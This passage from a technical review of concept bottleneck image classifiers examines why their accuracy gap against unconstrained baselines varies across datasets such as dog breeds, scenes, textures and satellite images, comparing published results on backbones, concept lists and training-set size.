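The dog gap was −0.05 points on the held-out images that guided the search. Results on those images are biased in the concept model's favor, because the method keeps whichever list does best on them. *AnyBottle* treats a mismatch between held-out and test results as a sign that the search has overfitted to the held-out images. The search may therefore have stopped before the dog list was long enough.

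Early stopping is probably not the whole explanation. Four other versions with graded scores, which simplify the search or skip adapting the autoencoder, have gaps of 1.4 to 2.3 points on the dogs. One of them uses 129 randomly chosen concepts and still loses 1.4 points. On Imagenette, the same four versions have gaps between −0.4 and 0.9 points. Every version has a larger gap on the dogs, but these results are not independent because the versions are tested on the same photographs.

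The similar length of the two lists, 34 and 37 concepts, is also less informative because it depends on the adaptation step. Without that step, the dissimilar classes needed 81 concepts and the dog classes only 36.

### Machines, mixtures and flowers

Another comparison is between Machines-15 and Mixed-20, though they differ slightly in number of classes. Machines-15 includes several similar vehicles, such as sports cars, convertibles and pickups, while Mixed-20 combines ten distinct animals with ten distinct machines. Despite having five fewer classes, Machines-15 needs 110 concepts, about seven per class, while Mixed-20 needs 76, about four per class.

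The machines need 89 to 143 concepts, depending on how closely the concept model must match the teacher before the search stops. The mixture needs 71 to 82, fewer than the machines at every setting. But the accuracy gap is smaller for the machines with both graded and yes-or-no scores, though by well under a point. In this pair, similar classes seem to require more concepts without widening the accuracy gap.

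On the 102 flower species, the concept model beats its teacher by 1.1 points, possibly because the teacher overfitted to the few training images per class. Flowers are a weak test of similarity, although they are often cited as a fine-grained task. The linear probe in the LaBo experiment reached 99.45% accuracy on them, so the species are evidently easy to separate with this backbone.

The gap is largest for skin lesions, which have only seven classes. Some lesion types are rare and the teacher model is weak, so similarity is one of several possible causes.

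### Are subtle concepts harder to detect?

If similarity between classes lowers accuracy, one possible reason is that the concepts separating them are subtle and hard to detect. *AnyBottle* measures the consistency of the images that activate each concept most strongly. The average is 0.32 for the unlike classes and for Mixed-20, 0.23 for the machines, 0.16 for the flowers and 0.11 for the dogs. Concepts are therefore less consistent where classes are more alike, which offers some support for this explanation. The difference is smaller when the measure uses only the patches that activate the concept, with averages of 0.44 for the unlike classes and 0.34 for the dogs. Many of the dog concepts probably refer to a consistent detail that a comparison of whole images misses. Low consistency also doesn't imply a loss of accuracy, as the flowers show.

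Tapli and colleagues propose a measure of how well a list of concepts suits a dataset, which needs no trained concept model. A vision-language model scores an image for every concept. The method rescales the scores, keeps the 100 highest and converts them into shares p that add up to 1. It then computes their entropy,

H = −Σ p log p.

If all 100 shares are equal, the entropy is log 100, or about 4.61. It is lower if a few concepts stand out, which Tapli and colleagues take as a sign of a suitable list.

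On ImageNet-100, relevant concepts have an average entropy of 3.66, compared with 4.50 for terms from Roman law. On CUB, the figures are 4.31 and 4.49. The difference is 0.84 on ImageNet-100 but only 0.19 on CUB. An entropy of 3.66 corresponds to an even spread over 39 concepts, and 4.31 to an even spread over 74. The CUB result could mean that the model has trouble picking out the right bird attributes.

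However, the ImageNet-100 list contains 4,751 phrases that GPT-3 wrote for particular classes, while the 370 concepts for CUB describe attributes that many species share. A bird can have a black wing, a white belly, a grey leg and dozens of other listed attributes at once, so even a model that detected all of them perfectly would spread its scores widely and get a high entropy. The cutoff also keeps the top 2% of the ImageNet-100 list but more than a quarter of the CUB list.

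The result also depends on the vision-language model. The next table shows the advantage of relevant concepts over Roman law terms for four models. A positive number means the relevant concepts have lower entropy.

| Vision-language model | ImageNet-100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| CLIP | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| FLAIR | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| SigLIP | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The difference between the datasets is large only with SAIL. With FLAIR and SigLIP, the advantage is slightly larger on CUB, and with CLIP, the Roman law terms do slightly better than the bird attributes. Most published concept models use CLIP, so the SAIL result is weak evidence about why those models lose accuracy.

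A more direct test is to compare a model's concept labels with people's. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) does this for computer-drawn 3D shapes, celebrity faces and CUB's birds, using the datasets' own concepts, such as "red wall", "wavy hair" and "striped wing". The first number in the table is precision, the share of concepts the model marked as present that are present according to the reference labels. The second is recall, the share of present concepts that the model found.

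| Model that labels the images | 3D shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels are best on birds and worst on simple shapes, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Debole and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on few computer-drawn images like the shapes. If so, a subtle attribute in a common kind of photograph may be easier to detect than an obvious one in a kind of picture that was rare in training.

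The high scores on birds may come partly from hints about the species. LLaVA's prompt template has a field for the class name, and a model given the name "cardinal" can answer "red" without relying on the image. Grounding DINO is the detector used in VLG-CBM, which normally searches an image only for concepts linked to the image's class. If Debole and colleagues kept that practice, it ruled out many of the detector's possible mistakes in advance. CLIP, whose scores depend only on the image and the phrase, does slightly worse on birds than on faces.

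Poor concept detection doesn't always lower class accuracy either. Debole and colleagues also trained concept models on these labels and rated how well they recognized each concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. On birds, the model trained on human labels scored 0.91 and the Label-free model scored 0.25, which is hard to interpret because random guessing should score 0.5. Yet the two models were almost equally good at identifying species, scoring 0.69 and 0.68 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Both used a backbone already trained on birds, while LaBo, which did not, scored only 0.27.

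### Birds with one attribute changed

For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) created pictures of familiar birds with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, to test whether concept models recognize attributes or only species.

When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, an ordinary image generator tends to draw a normal blue jay. These generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. Bader and colleagues generate two images from the same noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they average the two noise predictions wherever these are similar. The averaging is strong at first and then weakens, so the blue jay takes on the crown but keeps its other features. They discard the second image.

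The finished set has 38,400 images, 50 for each of 768 combinations of species and attribute. Bader and colleagues used only attributes that a vision-language model could recognize reliably in real CUB photographs. Just 45 of the 312 attributes passed. This suggests that many are hard to detect, though errors in CUB's annotations also lower the number. People then checked 40 generated images for each attribute, and the researchers kept an attribute only if people confirmed it in at least 90% of its images. The new attributes are therefore visible, yet Bader and colleagues found that concept models can't detect them reliably.

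Alshami and colleagues ran the test on six concept models trained on CUB. The models marked the new attribute as present in only 28% to 34% of the images and correctly marked the old attribute as absent in 50% to 61%. On ordinary CUB photographs, five of the six matched 95% or 96% of the concept labels.

A model that recognized the blue jay and predicted the usual blue jay attributes would score close to zero for both new and old attributes. A model that marked every attribute as absent would score 0% for new attributes and 100% for old ones. The six models fall between these extremes, so they seem either to respond partly to the change or to be confused by artificial images. Alshami and colleagues conclude that the models tend to memorize a list of attributes for each species, which CUB's species-wide labels encourage. But Bader and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained on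 labels for individual images and in general vision-language models, so species-wide labels can't be the only cause.

These results show that models have trouble detecting attributes of birds, but there is no matching set of altered everyday objects for comparison. A model might also fail to detect that a chainsaw is missing its chain. The experiment therefore can't show that concepts are harder to detect when classes are similar.

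### Missing, undetected and hidden differences

A concept model can confuse two similar classes because no concept on its list separates them, because it can't detect a concept that does, or because the photograph doesn't show the difference. These problems affect the accuracy gap differently.

Alshami and colleagues report an extreme case of missing concepts. PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which describe broad parts that many classes share. Three models that pass only yes-or-no concept answers to the label predictor predicted 98% of the concept labels correctly but classified 9% or 10% of images correctly. An unconstrained ResNet-50 reached 77%, so the gap is 67 or 68 points. A classifier given the true concepts got about 12% right, so better concept detection could have recovered only two or three points.

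On CUB, the same three models trail the unconstrained network by at most one point. CUB's 200 bird species probably look more alike than many of PartImageNet's classes, but its 112 concepts are detailed enough to give most species a different pattern. Models with graded scores lose only 2 to 6 points on PartImageNet, presumably because of leakage.

The skin lesion results in *AnyBottle* suggest that a similar shortage can occur without a fixed list of names. When the method used patterns learned from general images, the gap was 12.4 points. Adapting the patterns to lesions reduced it to 2.2. For the dogs, adapting them to dog images changed the gap from 1.4 to 1.8 points, which is within the variation between runs. The general patterns apparently already suited dogs, which are common in ordinary photographs.

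When the concept list is adequate but the model detects the concepts poorly, a classifier given the true concepts does well but the concept model does badly. Better labels or a backbone trained on similar images would then probably help more than a longer list. The altered birds are an example, because people can see the attributes that the models miss. Poor detection widens the gap only if the baseline can still use the visual difference. The backbone's features may contain that difference even when the concept scores don't reflect it.

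No concept list or detector can recover a detail that isn't in the picture. If a branch hides a bird's tail, the baseline can't use the tail's colour either, so both models may become less accurate without any change in the gap. The gap widens if the baseline recognizes the species from another feature, such as head shape, that isn't in the concept list. CUB's labels can mask this problem by rewarding a model for guessing a hidden tail's colour from the head, as in the CUB audit.

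## Why do scenes and textures lose more than ImageNet, with fewer classes?

In the original Label-free experiment, the accuracy gap was 4.9 points on Places365 (365 kinds of scene) and 4.2 points on ImageNet (1,000 classes). LaBo lost nothing on ImageNet, but it lost 4.4 points on textures (47 classes) and 3.8 on satellite scenes (45 classes). These gaps probably have different causes. The backbone seems to be responsible on Places365, while a shortage of training images is the best-supported explanation for textures and satellite scenes.

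### Scenes in a stricter concept model

Scenes also lose a lot of accuracy in the concept models of Tapli and colleagues, which have a non-linear layer before the concept scores. One version adds distillation, which trains the label predictor to match a linear probe's class scores for each image as well as predict the correct label. The table gives percent accuracy on both datasets with a ResNet-50 backbone.

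| Dataset | Classes | Linear probe | Concept model | With distillation | Gap | Gap with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 91.30 | 82.27 | 85.47 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| Places365 | 365 | 47.33 | 33.64 | 35.44 | 13.7 | 11.9 |

Distillation closes about a third of the gap on ImageNet-100 but only an eighth on Places365, even though Tapli and colleagues gave it twice the weight there. It may help less on Places365 because the probe it imitates misclassifies more than half of the scenes.

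Places365 has more classes than ImageNet-100, so this comparison can't separate the effect of scenes from that of class count. The result also depends on the measure, because the relative increase in errors is larger on ImageNet-100. With distillation, the concept model makes 67% more errors than the probe on ImageNet-100 and 23% more on Places365.

A lack of suitable concepts is an unlikely cause. On the entropy measure of Tapli and colleagues, where lower is better, the Places365 concepts score 3.08 and the ImageNet-100 concepts 3.66 with SAIL, the vision-language model that also scored the concepts in this experiment. This is weak evidence, because with the three other vision-language models the measure barely separates the scene concepts from terms of Roman law. *Discover-then-Name* also suggests that scenes are easy to describe, because they contain many whole objects, which are coarser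 concepts than the body parts that distinguish animals.

### A backbone that never learned the scenes

The Label-free experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels as the backbone for both Places365 and ImageNet. When Oikarinen and colleagues limited an ordinary classifier on this backbone to 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, its accuracy fell by 10.1 points on Places365 but only 1.8 on ImageNet. This classifier uses no concepts, so the difference must come from how well the features suit each task. A few features are enough to identify the classes a backbone has learned, as with the bird-trained network on CUB. The ImageNet backbone never learned to group kitchens or stadiums, so a classifier needs many more of its features to recognize them.

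The other three datasets follow the same pattern. The limit lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on CUB, whose backbone had learned the bird species, but by 5.8 on CIFAR-10 and 11.8 on CIFAR-100, whose backbone had not learned their classes. CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles, so the limit can also cause a large loss on tasks that don't involve scenes.

Without the limit on weights, the Label-free model loses less accuracy on Places365 than on ImageNet, which would be surprising if concepts described scenes badly.

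A more direct test is to train the backbone on scenes. Schrodi and colleagues did this in 2025 by matching each backbone to its dataset. The next table compares their accuracy gaps, in points, with the earlier gaps, which were measured using the same ImageNet-trained network for both datasets. VLG-CBM uses five effective concepts per class throughout.

| Concept model | Places365, ImageNet backbone | Places365, scene backbone | ImageNet, earlier experiment | ImageNet, Schrodi and colleagues |
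|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 4.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| VLG-CBM | 6.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

With VLG-CBM, Places365 lost 3.7 points more than ImageNet in the earlier experiments, and this difference disappears with the scene-trained backbone. With the Label-free model, the difference shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.2. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because different teams ran the experiments and the newer ImageNet network was also better trained. But the change is large for VLG-CBM, and it is in the direction we would expect if the backbone were the cause.

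The explanation also predicts that Places365 should have no special disadvantage when the backbone has learned neither its labels nor ImageNet's. CLIP is such a backbone, because it learned from images and their captions. The table gives accuracy gaps, in points, from *Discover-then-Name*, including those for CDM, another model that uses CLIP to score its concepts.

| Concept model | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Places365, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Places365, ViT-B/16 |
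|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 5.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| CDM | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| *Discover-then-Name* | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

When both datasets use the same backbone, Places365 usually loses less accuracy than ImageNet, as it does in five of the six pairs. The exception is CDM with ViT-B/16. Du and colleagues found another when they ran the Label-free model on CLIP's ViT-L/14, where Places365 lost 5.2 points and ImageNet lost 4.4.

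### Do stronger backbones shrink the gap?

Tapli and colleagues tested four backbones on ImageNet-100, pairing each with four vision-language models to score the concepts. The table gives the linear probe's accuracy in percent and the concept models' gaps in percentage points.

| Backbone | Linear probe | Gap, CLIP | Gap, SAIL | Gap, FLAIR | Gap, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.30 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
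| DINOv2 | 92.72 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Franca | 94.10 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

The ResNet has the largest average gap, 3.3 points, and the Perception Encoder the smallest, 1.7. A stronger backbone doesn't always have a smaller gap, though, since Franca beats DINOv2 as a linear probe but has a larger average gap. The proportional increase in errors doesn't always shrink with a stronger backbone either. With SAIL, the concept model makes 66% more errors than the probe on the ResNet and 87% more on the Perception Encoder.

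In Tapli and colleagues' results, the accuracy gap depends more on the vision-language model than on the backbone. They conclude that the backbone matters more, which fairly describes the accuracies themselves. But averaged over backbones, the gap is 0.8 points with SigLIP and 4.5 with SAIL, a larger difference than between any two backbones. Their 11.9-point gap on Places365 came from SAIL, so a different vision-language model might shrink it considerably.

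On Places365, stronger CLIP backbones haven't narrowed the gap. The Label-free model's gap rises from 4.4 to 4.5 points from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 in *Discover-then-Name*, and from 4.4 to 5.2 from ResNet-50 to ViT-L/14 in Du and colleagues' experiment. On ImageNet, the same changes of backbone reduced the gap by 1.0 and 2.7 points. For scenes, training on the right labels seems to matter more than the backbone's general strength. Tapli and colleagues' best model for Places365 uses the Perception Encoder and reaches 54.64%, but they give no linear probe for that backbone, so its gap is unknown.

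### Scenes with two names

Overlapping labels are another possible explanation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) studied Places2 in *Knowledge Guided Disambiguation for Large-Scale Scene Classification with Multi-Resolution CNNs*. Places365 comes from this collection, whose classes included both "cubicle office" and "office cubicles", and both "baseball field" and "stadium baseball". Places365 may not include every such pair, but what counts as one kind of scene is still partly a matter of opinion, and categories start to overlap as their number grows. On SUN397, another scene dataset, people choose the wrong class about 30% of the time.

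Accuracies on Places365 seem close to a ceiling. Switching from CLIP's ResNet-50 to its ViT-B/16 raises the linear probe's accuracy by 6.9 points on ImageNet but by only 1.7 on Places365, to 55.1%. The concept model does not exceed 55.1% even on the much stronger Perception Encoder.

However, a ceiling lowers the accuracy of both models, and by itself it should shrink the gap. Suppose a concept model loses 4 points on scenes with clear labels. If half of the test images came from pairs of indistinguishable classes, both models would have to guess on that half, and the overall gap would fall to 2 points. The loss can still be large as a share of baseline accuracy because the baseline is low, which is probably why Places365 stands out more by that measure (10.0% against 5.5% for ImageNet) than in points.

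Overlap between classes could widen the gap if the baseline can tell two classes apart using something the concepts leave out. The Places images came from search engines, with the scene names as keywords. Searches for "baseball field" and "stadium baseball" might return photographs in slightly different styles. A linear probe could learn to recognize that difference, even though the same list of objects would describe both scenes. This is conjecture, and the results on SUN397 count against it. SUN397's labels are ambiguous enough to mislead people, yet the hyperbolic concept model of Uyterlinde and colleagues loses less accuracy on it than on ImageNet at every concept budget.

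A second difficulty, according to Wang and colleagues, is that images within one class vary widely. Their "kitchen" class ranges from whole rooms to a single person with food. Such a class may need more concepts than a sparse label predictor allows, in which case the limit on weights would reduce accuracy more. No experiment separates this effect from the backbone's.

### Sixty images per texture

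The backbone explanation doesn't apply to LaBo, which has no limit on weights and uses CLIP for every dataset. But its training sets differ greatly in size. According to Yang and colleagues, LaBo trains on 2,820 texture images (60 per class) and 3,150 satellite images (70 per class), compared with about 1,280 images per class on ImageNet. Their experiments with fewer images help show how much this matters. The table gives LaBo's gap in points.

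| Training images per class | Textures | Satellite scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11.9 | −6.1 | −8.8 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| All | 4.4 | 3.8 | −0.1 |

With 16 images per class, textures lose 2.0 points more than ImageNet. With all the images, they lose 4.5 points more, so a little over half of that difference appears only with ImageNet's extra images. For satellite scenes, the difference from ImageNet grows from 1.1 to 3.8 points, so the extra images account for more than two thirds of it.

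The other datasets show the same pattern. Five of the eleven have at least 450 training images per class, and their average gap falls from 2.6 points with 16 images per class to 0.8 when all training images are used. The other six have between 20 and 76 images per class, and their average gap hardly changes, from 2.2 to 2.3 points. Because each dataset is compared with itself, differences in subject matter can't explain the change.

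Having few images per class doesn't always produce a large gap, though. LaBo loses only 0.1 points on flowers, with 40 images per class, and 0.6 points on human actions, with 76. The gap is also already larger on textures than on ImageNet at 16 images per class, so something besides the number of images must contribute.

It is unknown whether several hundred images per class would close the gap on textures. Researchers could answer the same question for satellite scenes without collecting new images, because the dataset has 700 images per class and Yang and colleagues set aside 560 of them for testing.

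### When the class name is the concept

A texture's name is itself a visual property, so the obvious concept for explaining why a surface is "wrinkled" is "wrinkled". LaBo prevents this by replacing any class name in a phrase with a more general word, so that "leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower". For textures, this should remove the most useful word.

In practice, other words convey much of the meaning. LaBo's top phrases for "wrinkled" compare it to crumpled paper and cloth, and one for "spiralled" is "tight, spiralling curls". The top phrases for "pitted" are less helpful, since one is "always smooth".

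Yang and colleagues also tested LaBo with the class names left in, using 16 training images per class and CLIP's ViT-B/32. Accuracy on textures rose only from 64.8% to 65.4%, still well below the linear probe's 68.7%. Accuracy on food rose by 1.8 points, although a dish's name is a less obvious visual concept than a texture's. At least with this backbone and so few images, removing the names explains at most a small part of the loss on textures.

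### Does CLIP know what the words look like?

The class names may help so little because CLIP is poor at matching them to textures. Gong and colleagues report how accurately CLIP's ViT-L/14 classifies images from the class names alone, without training on the dataset. The gap between this accuracy and the linear probe's gives a rough idea of how much information in the image features CLIP can't connect to the right words.

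| Dataset | CLIP with class names | Linear probe | Difference | LaBo's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | 72.9 | 83.9 | 11.0 | −0.1 |
| Textures | 57.1 | 81.7 | 24.6 | 4.4 |
| Satellite scenes | 64.9 | 95.0 | 30.1 | 3.8 |
| Aircraft | 31.8 | 64.0 | 32.3 | 2.6 |

Across all eleven datasets, this difference has a rank correlation of 0.65 with LaBo's gap, just significant at the 5% level. The gap's correlation with the number of training images per class is −0.54, and with the number of classes only −0.3. Weak matching of images and text is therefore a good candidate to explain the part of the gap that the shortage of images doesn't. But this is only a correlation among eleven datasets, and flowers don't fit it well, with a difference of 20 points and almost no gap.

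Of eleven datasets, longer descriptions help CLIP most on textures and satellite scenes. Gong and colleagues also tried CuPL, in which a language model writes descriptions of each class for CLIP to match. It raised accuracy by 5.6 points on textures and 7.0 on satellite scenes, but by only about half a point on ImageNet. The gain on textures suggests that a texture's name isn't such a natural concept for CLIP.

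Human ratings of LaBo's phrases are less clear evidence. Annotators looked at the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for each phrase and marked those it described. They marked 9% of the images for textures and 14% for satellite scenes, against an average of 14% across all eleven datasets. But they marked only 6% for CIFAR-10, where LaBo loses just 0.35 points. The small, blurry CIFAR images may have been hard to judge.

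The concept model of Gong and colleagues loses only 0.2 points on textures with the same training images, so 60 images per class can be enough. Its classifier is easier to train because it works on 768 rebuilt features and starts from CLIP's embeddings of the class names, whereas LaBo has to learn about 110,000 weights, one for each pair of texture and phrase. This suggests that the shortage of images hurts LaBo because it learns so many weights. The small loss is little evidence of whether the phrases describe textures well, because Gong and colleagues' model uses hundreds of concepts for each image.

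On satellite scenes, that model still loses 1.7 points, less than half of LaBo's 3.8. The viewpoint of the descriptions may be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what each scene looks like without saying that the pictures were taken from above. Some of the phrases suit a person standing on the ground, such as "waves are gentle" for a beach. One phrase for a railway describes the tramline running the length of a tennis court. Gong and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the satellite images themselves. Better phrases could account for some of the improvement, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell how much.
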